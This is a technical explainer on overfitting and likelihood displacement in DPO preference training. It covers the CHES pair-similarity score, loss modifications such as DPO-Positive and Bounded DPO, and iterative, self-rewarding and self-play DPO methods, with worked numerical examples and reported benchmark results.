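The softmax example left out the half of the DPO update that raises the preferred token. Suppose B is the preferred token and D the rejected one. Raising B changes its logit by $\eta(1 - p_B)$ and every other token's logit by $-\eta p_i$. Adding the changes from lowering D cancels all the terms that depend on the probabilities, so B's logit rises by $\eta$, D's falls by $\eta$ and the others stay the same. With a step of size 1, the probabilities become 0.52, 0.41, 0.07 and 0.003. The preferred token's probability has doubled, and the most likely token's has fallen.

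In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proved that the preferred token can never become less likely during training on a single pair of one-token answers if the network's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed. They conclude that squeezing cannot fully explain why preferred responses become less likely.

Longer responses leave more room for squeezing. The two pushes cancel only where the model is predicting from the same preceding text, which ends at the first token where the responses differ. After that point, the push against the rejected response acts alone on the policy's predictions of how to continue that response. This can make the preferred response less likely only if the change carries over to different text through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland's analysis includes a term for this carry-over, and they acknowledge that the combined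 effect is more complicated than their one-token example.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for when preferred responses become less likely on average while the loss falls. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Earlier researchers had blamed the decline on long responses, large datasets, limited model capacity or the fine-tuning stage. To rule these out, the team trained each model on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt presented a statement and asked whether the model would say it. Each model received a short round of supervised fine-tuning, then 100 steps of DPO. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over up to ten prompts.

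| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and another spelling of No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other spellings of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah, and other spellings of No |
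| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and other spellings of Sure |

The fall in the probability of Llama's preferred answer from 0.99 to 0.03 was harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer, meaning tokens that differ only in a capital letter or a leading space. Training was harmful when the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings. For example, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". The same happened with IPO in place of DPO, and in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

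Squeezing predicts the opposite in most of these tests. The preferred token was already the model's most probable one, so lowering the probability of the dispreferred token should have made the preferred token even more likely.

The alternative explanation is based on how a network computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$, called an unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. DPO changes both kinds of vector. It moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. This raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way, whether or not the token appeared in the comparison.

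An invented example shows how training a model to prefer No over Never can make Yes more likely. Suppose each word's vector is a single number measuring how negative the word is, with Yes at −1, No at 1 and Never at 2. Training then moves in the direction 1 − 2 = −1, towards less negative words. A step of size 1 changes the logit of Yes by +1, No by −1 and Never by −2.

| | Yes | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) |
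|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| After one step | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| After two steps | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.004 |

The gap between the logits of No and Never widens at every step, as the loss requires. Subtracting the two vectors removes what the words share, which is that both express refusal, and keeps only their difference. The example leaves out the training of the unembeddings, which always favours the preferred token. Displacement happens when the movement of $h$ outweighs that effect. In the models that Razin and colleagues tested, the difference vector pointed mostly in directions unrelated to the preferred token's own vector, so other words could gain considerable probability.

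### Scoring pairs by similarity

For whole responses, the analysis leads to a measure of similarity that a developer can compute before training. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

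A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. If $S_w = (3, 1)$ and $S_l = (4, 1)$, the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If $S_l = (-1, 3)$ instead, it is 0 − 10 = −10. Computing the scores takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training. In the theory, each pair of positions is weighted by a coefficient that varies in size and sign, but the score simplifies this by treating every coefficient as 1. On average, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive.

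Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. In every model, higher-scoring groups produced larger falls in the preferred responses' log-probability, while the lowest-scoring groups produced a rise. Two other measures of similarity, the edit distance between the responses and the inner product of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict the falls.

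Nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs therefore often have a longer rejected response, and removing them would leave a dataset in which people seem to prefer long answers. To avoid this, the team replaced the sums with averages over positions before filtering any data.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

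The most troubling result came when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of the requests in the dataset, SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

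DPO on these pairs made the models *less* likely to refuse. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The team trained the models only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, much like the pair "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs with two non-refusals had the same effect.

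The model had written both responses in every pair, so on-policy data alone do not prevent the problem. (The team generated the pairs once, before training, so they became more off-policy as the model changed.) A comparison dataset contained human-labelled responses from various other models, and each pair had one refusal and one answer that complied. Training on these off-policy pairs made the preferred responses more likely and did not reduce refusals. In this experiment, a clear contrast within each pair mattered more than whether the policy had written the responses.

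Razin and colleagues do not claim that such failures always occur. DPO has improved many chat models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless when a prompt has many acceptable answers. But mathematics problems have few correct responses, so almost any displacement does harm. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO has tended to lower scores on reasoning tests.

### Adding a supervised term

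The most direct remedy is to reward the preferred response for its own probability as well as for its lead over the rejected one. Developers add a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The weight α is hard to choose. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly the two loss terms raise the likelihood of the preferred response. The supervised term has weight α, and the DPO term has weight β times σ(−margin). At the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the DPO weight is 0.05 at the start of training and about 0.005 once the margin reaches 3, while the supervised weight stays at 1. The model then mostly learns to imitate the preferred responses. With α at 0.1 or less, the loss behaves much like ordinary DPO.

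Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5B Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Ordinary DPO lowered the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. Adding the supervised term with α = 1 led to a different kind of overfitting, in which the preferred responses approached a probability of 100% and the policy moved far from the reference model. The supervised term did not help in the chat tests by Nguyen and colleagues either.

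DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when needed. It subtracts a penalty from the margin if the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\text{margin} - \lambda \max\big(0,\, -h_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

Under ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, a pair whose preferred and rejected responses have log-ratios of +5 and −5 has the same loss, 0.31, as a pair with −5 and −15. Adding the penalty with λ = 5 leaves the first pair's loss unchanged. The second pair's preferred response has an implicit reward of −0.5, so the penalty is 2.5 and the loss rises to 1.70.

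DPO-Positive's penalty applies only while the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model. Once its probability returns to that level, training can again lower the loss by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero. In a small test with four responses per prompt, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive kept the preferred response's probability from falling but sometimes barely raised it, and probability still moved to responses outside the data.

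Their own method, Bounded DPO, limits how much training can increase the margin by making the rejected response less likely. To compute the margin, it replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. An equal mixture cannot fall below half the reference model's probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability can add at most β log 2 to the margin, or about 0.07 at β = 0.1. Any further increase has to come from making the preferred response more likely. For a single pair, they prove that the preferred response keeps at least half of its original probability as long as the loss never rises.

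The table compares the methods on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO has the highest score in each column, but its lead is a point or less. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so gaps this small could be due to chance. All these methods keep preferred responses from becoming less likely during training, but the effect on test scores is small and uneven.

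Other researchers have re-examined DPO's derivation. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to an implicit reward that doesn't account for unseen responses, and adds a term that conserves the pair's total probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to the KL divergence that keep training stable.

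### Filtering out similar pairs

If pairs with similar responses cause the damage, a developer can leave them out. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose. Adding a supervised term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the fall, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

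The filter had to discard most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. SORRY-Bench supplied only about 370 training prompts, so 5% is about 18 pairs. A developer with 60,000 pairs might accept losing so much of the data, but one who had paid experts to label a few thousand might not.

Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to get the highest scores. A simpler rule, keeping only pairs with one of each, might therefore provide much of the benefit. That rule has no obvious counterpart in general chat, where responses differ by degrees, so a score would be more useful there. Razin and colleagues have not tested whether filtering improves general instruction following. Filtering could also remove valuable comparisons between two good answers, which might teach a model finer distinctions.

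A supervised term helps keep the probability of the recorded preferred response from falling, but it leaves the misleading comparison in the training data. Filtering removes the comparison, along with the information it contains.

### Whether a falling likelihood matters

Some decline is close to unavoidable in the standard procedure. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so the average log-ratio over them is roughly

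$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

When the reference model matches the distribution of preferred responses, the average log-ratio of policy to reference probability on those responses is zero if the two models are identical and negative if they differ. Suppose half the preferred responses to a prompt are good and half are mediocre, each having beaten something worse, and the reference model writes both kinds equally often. If the trained policy writes the good kind 90% of the time and the mediocre kind 10%, the log-ratios are log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. Their average is −0.51, so the average log-probability of the preferred responses has fallen even though the policy has improved.

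In the Pythia summarisation runs, win rates also first rose and then declined as the average implicit reward of preferred responses fell on held-out data. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement under this procedure.

This argument explains why the average log-probability of many preferred responses must fall, but not where the lost probability goes, so the failures that Razin and colleagues found are still a problem. The log-probability of "No" falls whether its probability moves to a different spelling of "No" or to "Yes". A developer who sees the preferred responses becoming less likely therefore needs to sample the policy's answers to find out whether the change is harmful.

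The push against rejected responses may also be useful. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues separated its effect from that of the push towards preferred responses. They collected a fully trained DPO policy's answers to held-out prompts. Then they used the saved checkpoints to calculate whether each push, on its own, would have made those answers more likely.

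For Pythia-2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, what moved the policy towards its final answers depended on the prompts. On new UltraFeedback prompts, raising the probability of preferred responses moved it in that direction, while lowering the probability of rejected ones did not clearly do so. On prompts from the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, which were not in the training data, raising the preferred responses moved the policy towards its final answers early in training, while lowering the rejected ones held it back. Later in training, lowering the rejected responses moved the policy towards its final answers. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late change.

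Wang and colleagues suggest that this late effect may help DPO generalise to unfamiliar prompts. The measurement cannot establish that, because it records movement towards the policy's final answers, whether good or bad. Removing the push early in training, when it opposed the final answers, lowered the win rate, which is more direct evidence that the push is useful. Removing the push towards preferred responses late in training also lowered the win rate. Each push seems to restrain the other when the other is dominant.

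They also question how far the squeezing effect generalises. It describes one training step that lowers the probability of one response, and they argue that the effect need not keep the same direction over thousands of steps, as the policy changes and the two pushes interact.

The paper's modified DPO gradually shifts weight from the preferred responses to the rejected ones during training. It beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval for Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B, averaged over three runs. The schedule is hard to reconcile with the paper's own intervention, in which switching off the push against rejected responses lowered the win rate, because it starts with that push switched off. But it also doubles the weight on the preferred responses at that stage, which may explain the difference.

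## How iterative methods generate new comparisons each round

Most of the fixes so far change the loss or discard some pairs, but leave the recorded responses unchanged. Iterative training replaces the responses, so the comparisons track the policy as it changes.

The idea is older than DPO. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the teams behind Claude and Llama 2, who collected preferences on successive versions of a model and trained with proximal policy optimisation. Xu, Lee and colleagues (December 2023) applied it to DPO in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They had found that repeated rounds improved results with their own preference loss, and they showed that the same procedure turns DPO into "iterative DPO".

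### The loop

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score the responses with the label source.
4. Form pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, and drop any ties.
5. Run DPO on the new pairs, perhaps mixed with older ones.
6. Either keep the reference model or replace it with the policy just trained.
7. Return to step 1 with the new policy, and stop when its answers no longer improve on held-out prompts.

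For example, the prompt in one round might be a user asking how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The policy writes four answers, and a reward model scores them.

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| A: blot it, rinse it in cold water, then soak it in detergent | 3.1 |
| B: the same advice in three times as many words | 2.6 |
| C: buy a stain remover | 1.4 |
| D: iron the stain until it fades | −0.5 |

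Pairing the best response with the worst produces the preference pair A over D. If the scores are right, the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers A is 97%, but the training data includes only the fact that A won. Suppose DPO at β = 0.1 raises A's log-ratio to +2 and lowers D's to −8. The margin is then 1, A has become about 7 times as likely, and D about 3,000 times less likely. B and C are not in any pair, so their probabilities change only through the shared parameters.

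In the next round the policy hardly ever recommends ironing. Its four new answers score 3.3, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.2, and the gap of 1.1 between best and worst corresponds to a 75% preference. A fixed dataset would have kept presenting A and D. If the first round had instead moved probability to a bad answer that no pair contained, that answer would probably appear among the new samples, and the label source could mark it down. However, an unreliable scorer will get the order wrong more often when the gap is smaller.

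### How often to resample

A developer can sample responses once from the reference model, label them and train on the resulting pairs, but those pairs are on-policy only at the first step. At the other extreme, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) samples and labels two new responses per prompt at every training step.

In the first round of their iterative method, Dong and colleagues make two passes over about 20,000 pairs in batches of 128, so the policy is updated about 310 times before it generates new responses. In the Pythia runs, which used the same batch size, many low-β policies performed best after about 180 updates. The comparison is rough because the models and learning rates differ, but a single round can be long enough for over-optimisation to begin.

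Sampling at every step uses far more labels. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in behaviour after about 2,000 steps, which takes 256,000 labelled pairs, while three rounds of the other method take about 60,000. Generating text can take less time than training on it. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that generating 50,000 responses took 1.45 hours on eight GPUs. Training took 4.3 hours in the first round and 8.6 hours in each later round, when the dataset was twice as large. This method sampled only one response per prompt, so methods that sample 16 need correspondingly more computing time for generation.

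### Which responses to pair

Most of these methods pair the best response with the worst. Dong and colleagues justify this as exploration, since the two responses should differ as much as possible while staying close to what the policy writes. Picking the best of $n$ samples changes the distribution of responses only a little, because the KL divergence of the new distribution from the policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.2 for eight samples.

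However, choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses also selects for the scorer's mistakes. If a scorer slightly overrates long answers, the highest-scoring of 16 responses will tend to be a long one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found that their preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They subtracted a penalty for each character from the score and tuned it until the average length difference was close to zero. When one model was trained on new pairs alone, the penalty raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.3% to 18.9%.

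A different problem is that a judge that awards only whole points often gives several responses the same score. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), such a judge scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, which left between 2,957 and 3,696 usable pairs per round.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, prefer closer pairs. One model, the Proposer, writes a question and a hint. A second model, the Generator, answers with and without the hint, and DPO treats the hinted answer as preferred. The method then measures how far the hint shifts the Generator's predictions:

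$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $h$ the hint and $a_1, \dots, a_T$ the tokens of the unaided answer. A large δ means the unaided answer is much less likely once the model has seen the hint. The team trains the Proposer to produce large values of δ, but runs DPO only on the half of the resulting pairs with the smallest δ. They argue that the model learns little from easily separated pairs, and that pairs with a large shift violate DPO's implicit KL constraint and make training unstable. The second argument relies on a constraint that DPO enforces only weakly, though hinted answers far from the model's usual output could still cause problems.

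In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, by contrast, the pairs with similar responses caused the harm. The two findings can both hold, because Razin and colleagues measured similarity in the model's internal representation, whereas δ measures a change in likelihood. A developer who chooses closer pairs should still check which responses gain the lost probability.

### Prompts and older pairs

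Dong and colleagues split 60,000 prompts across three rounds, so the policy sees unfamiliar questions in each round. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) reuse the same prompts because each has a known correct answer. A question yields a useful pair only if the policy gives at least one right and one wrong response, so the number of pairs falls as the policy improves. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, their three rounds yielded about 20,000, 11,000 and 5,000 pairs. They made sampling more random in late rounds, hoping to find more errors.

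Teams also differ in how they use older pairs. Pang and colleagues train only on the newest pairs, but suggest that keeping the old ones might help. Dong and colleagues keep all the pairs. Chen, Liu and colleagues draw half of each round's data from the original preference dataset, because the new labels come from an imperfect scorer and training on them alone might erase what the policy had learned. In their tests on a 7B model, an equal mixture beat training on either source alone.

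### Fixed or moving reference model

Dong et al. and Guo et al. keep the original fine-tuned model as the reference in every round. Pang et al., both Chen teams and *G-Zero* replace the reference with the latest policy at the start of each round, so β restrains the policy's movement only within that round.

The formula for the optimal policy shows what follows. If round $t$ uses rewards $r_t$ and training reaches the optimum, then $\pi_t \propto \pi_{t-1}\, e^{r_t/\beta}$. Substituting each round into the next gives

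$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x,y)\Big)$$

If the scorer never changes, its scores over $T$ rounds sum to $T r$, so $T$ rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/T. The KL bound that Song and colleagues proved for RLHF therefore grows from $2R'/\beta$ to $2R'T/\beta$. For scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 20 after one round and 60 after three.

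Suppose the starting policy chooses between two responses and gives the preferred one a probability of 1%. If the preferred response's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, each round multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

| Round | Probability of the favoured response | KL from the previous policy | KL from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
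| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

Each round moves the policy by at most 0.42, but the total movement reaches 4.32, more than four times the sum of the steps. With a fixed reference model and the same rewards, every round has the same optimum, and the response stays at 7%. A moving reference therefore helps when a good answer starts out rare, but it is dangerous if the scorer misjudges that answer. If later scorers' rewards conflict with earlier ones, they partly cancel when summed, which slows the drift.

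Replacing the reference model also has an immediate effect in real training, which stops short of the optimum. The policy and its new reference start out identical, so every margin returns to zero and every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5. With a fixed reference, a pair that the policy has already separated by a margin of 1 would start the round with a weight of 0.27.

### Labels from a separate model

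Dong and colleagues trained a reward model on a mixture of public preference datasets and used it to judge answers in place of human annotators, whom open-source projects can seldom afford. They ran three rounds, starting from their own fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.2% to 31.3%, the MT-Bench score from 7.69 to 8.46, and accuracy on school mathematics from 74.2% to 80.7%. They conjecture that the method works because a model trained to judge answers generalises to new text better than one trained to write them.

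Guo and colleagues object that the reward model has the same weakness as offline DPO, since it was trained on old responses but has to score new ones. They instead have a large general-purpose language model choose between the two responses, which it sees in both orders. They also tested a version of their method that used a reward model to label the responses, and it won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the version with the language-model judge, with Gemini Pro picking the winners.

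The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models. The method has no rounds, so the results are grouped by the judge's size. On the Reddit summaries, the trained policy beat the fine-tuned starting model 82% of the time when the judge was no larger than the policy, 87% with a medium-sized judge and 95% with the largest. A small judge could also improve a larger policy. PaLM 2-S, trained on PaLM 2-XS's choices, beat its starting model on helpfulness 77% of the time.

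Rewording the judge's instructions changes what the policy learns without requiring a new dataset. Telling the judge to favour "helpful and very short" answers cut the average length from about 120 tokens to 40. Human ratings also fell, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.26, only slightly above the starting model's 3.19. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replace the judge's choice with a numerical score and DPO with a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning. They report better results than the original method and closer agreement between AI and human labels.

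### Labels from the policy itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the policy grade its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. In each round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt and graded every answer three times on a scale up to 5. They then trained the policy with DPO on pairs made from the answers with the highest and lowest average grades. The two rounds used 3,964 and 6,942 pairs. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% before the first round to 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second.

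The policy also became somewhat better at judging answers. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Most of the improvement had come earlier, when training on grading examples raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Longer answers may explain part of the gain in win rate, because the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters and this benchmark score was not corrected for length. In a small blind test, the researchers also preferred the later models. Performance on mathematics and reasoning improved little.

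The gains depend on the starting model. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran a length-controlled version of the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had extensive preference training, and the model's MT-Bench score stayed below its starting value in all four rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the policy judge individual reasoning steps, and reports improvement from its first model to its fourth.

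A policy trained with DPO already contains another scorer, its implicit reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues label 16 responses per prompt with

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)}$$

minus the length penalty. This is the change that the previous round made, so each round tends to continue in the direction of the last. On 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same dataset, UltraFeedback. Two rounds raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a 7B model from 12.7% to 20.7%, and that of an 8B model from 18.2% to 27.6%. The team did not find continued improvement beyond three rounds.

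*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a still simpler scorer, the log-probability that the current policy gives to a response, with the reference model reset every round. Putting that reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$. At β = 1, a policy that gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40% raises the first to 69% after one round and 84% after two. Each round makes the likelier answer more likely, which helps only if that answer is the better one. A policy that grades answers in words can do better, because recognising a good answer may be easier than writing one.

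### Labels from known answers

When a mathematics problem has a recorded solution, the label source only has to check the final answer. Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They added a supervised term for the preferred solution, averaged over its tokens, to the DPO loss. Accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 55.6% to 81.6% over four rounds.

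The results depend on the loss function as well as on iteration. With the first round's pairs, ordinary DPO reached 61.8% and the combined loss reached 73.1%. On the harder competition problems of MATH, ordinary DPO left accuracy at 12.4%, about where it started, while the first round with the combined loss raised it to 17.7%. Checking the final answer doesn't test the reasoning behind it. On four-option science questions, a model can guess right a quarter of the time, and the bad reasoning behind a lucky guess is then treated as preferred. Accuracy on ARC still improved in each round.

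SPIN, the self-play method of Chen, Deng and colleagues, needs no judgements. It takes a supervised fine-tuning dataset, treats each recorded answer as preferred and the previous policy's answer to the same prompt as rejected, and runs DPO with the previous policy as the reference model. The theory assumes that people wrote the recorded answers, but in the experiments they came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models.

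Training should stop by itself once the policy's answers are indistinguishable from the recorded ones. Let $p_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of recorded answers. The team proved that a policy which minimises the loss exactly satisfies

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Apart from a constant, each round multiplies the policy's error relative to the data, $\log(\pi_t/p_{\text{data}})$, by $1 - 1/\beta$. At β = 1, the policy matches the data after one round. At β = 0.1, the value used in most of the experiments, the factor is −9, so an exact solution would overshoot and end up much further from the data. The scores still rose steadily, presumably because two epochs of training stop far short of the exact minimum. In the final round, the team raised β to 5, which makes the factor 0.8 and the update stable.

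Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the target also limits how far the policy can improve, since the policy can at best imitate the dataset. Their gains shrank from 2.7 points in the first round to 0.2 in the fourth.

The table collects the results that the teams reported round by round. The measures differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
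|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy as judge (Yuan and colleagues) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 | | |
| Implicit reward, 8B model (Chen, Liu and colleagues) | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | | |
| Checked answers (Pang and colleagues) | GSM8K accuracy | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| Checked answers (Pang and colleagues) | ARC accuracy | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | |
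| Checked answers (Pang and colleagues) | MATH accuracy | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | |
| Recorded answers as winners (Chen, Deng and colleagues) | Average of six tests | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.2 |

In every row, the first round brings the largest gain. With the policy as judge, the second round adds nearly as much as the first, but the answers also grew much longer, and that row's score does not correct for length.

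### What each method was for

Only some of these teams set out to prevent overfitting. Guo and colleagues wanted to remove the mismatch between old responses and a changing policy, though they also report that offline DPO overfit rapidly in their runs. Dong and colleagues likewise started from the problem that a finite dataset cannot cover the responses a trained policy will generate.

The other teams mainly wanted more improvement from the same human effort. Yuan and colleagues hoped to get past the limits of human-written preference data, and Chen, Deng and colleagues to get more from a fine-tuning dataset. Chen, Liu and colleagues sought to improve a model already trained with DPO without outside feedback, and Pang and colleagues to extend preference training to reasoning. A rising score in one of these papers shows that another round helped, but not that the earlier policy had overfitted,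 since that policy may simply not have learned enough.

### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

The round-by-round results above are all from 2024 and used models such as Llama 2 and the first Llama 3, which newer models have long since overtaken. DPO has stayed in use, as Lambert's examples of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 show. *Thomson* describes a model trained with two stages of DPO and then reinforcement learning, although a second DPO stage does not necessarily use new samples from the policy.

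*G-Zero* describes reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers as the basis of recent self-improvement in mathematics and code, where Pang and colleagues had used DPO. Its own recipe, from May 2026, is for tasks without a checkable answer. It trains the Proposer with reinforcement learning and the Generator with DPO on new pairs each round, with a moving reference model. The reported gains include 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.2 points on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. These recipes show that fixed-stage DPO, repeated rounds and reinforcement learning are all in use, but they are too few to establish which is most common.

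## Whether fresh comparisons reduce overfitting

New pairs from the current policy act on some causes of overfitting and leave others alone.

### Which causes new pairs address

Fresh comparisons most clearly help with the missing constraints on unseen responses. Suppose training on a fixed dataset has moved 80% of the policy's probability to a bad response that no recorded pair contains. If the developer samples two new responses, there is a 32% chance that exactly one of them is the bad one, and training on that pair once it is labelled teaches the policy to avoid the bad response. With eight samples, the chance of drawing both the bad response and an alternative is 83%. But the correction has to come in time. Once the bad response has 99.8% of the probability, eight samples include an alternative less than 2% of the time, and the label source can't express a preference between identical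 responses.

New pairs also restore some of the missing KL penalty, because the DPO loss acts partly like that penalty when it is computed on the current policy's own responses, as Nguyen and colleagues showed. The effect weakens during a round as the policy moves away from the one that generated the pairs, and it returns when the next round begins.

Squeezing should weaken too, because a response the policy has just written is rarely improbable. But displacement caused by similar responses may get worse, since two responses from the same policy are often alike. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the model had written both responses in every pair, and training still made it refuse less often.

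When the label source always prefers the same response, the margin between the two responses has no finite target, even with new pairs. On-policy sampling makes the margin grow more slowly, though, because the pair appears less often as the policy comes to favour one response. If a policy generates responses A and B equally often, half of its two-response samples contain one of each, but if it generates A 99% of the time, only about 2% do. A fixed dataset presents the pair at the same rate in every epoch.

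An annotator who picks the worse answer one time in five will be just as error-prone on new pairs. Such errors can cancel out over many similar pairs, and replacing the pairs each round makes it harder for the network to memorise the mislabelled ones. But a reward model that overrates long answers will do so in every round. New pairs also cannot make cyclic preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

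### How one round can improve the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a theoretical reason to expect more from fresh pairs than from a larger fixed set. Their proof concerns a simplified policy that describes each response by $d$ numbers, called features, and has one adjustable weight per feature:

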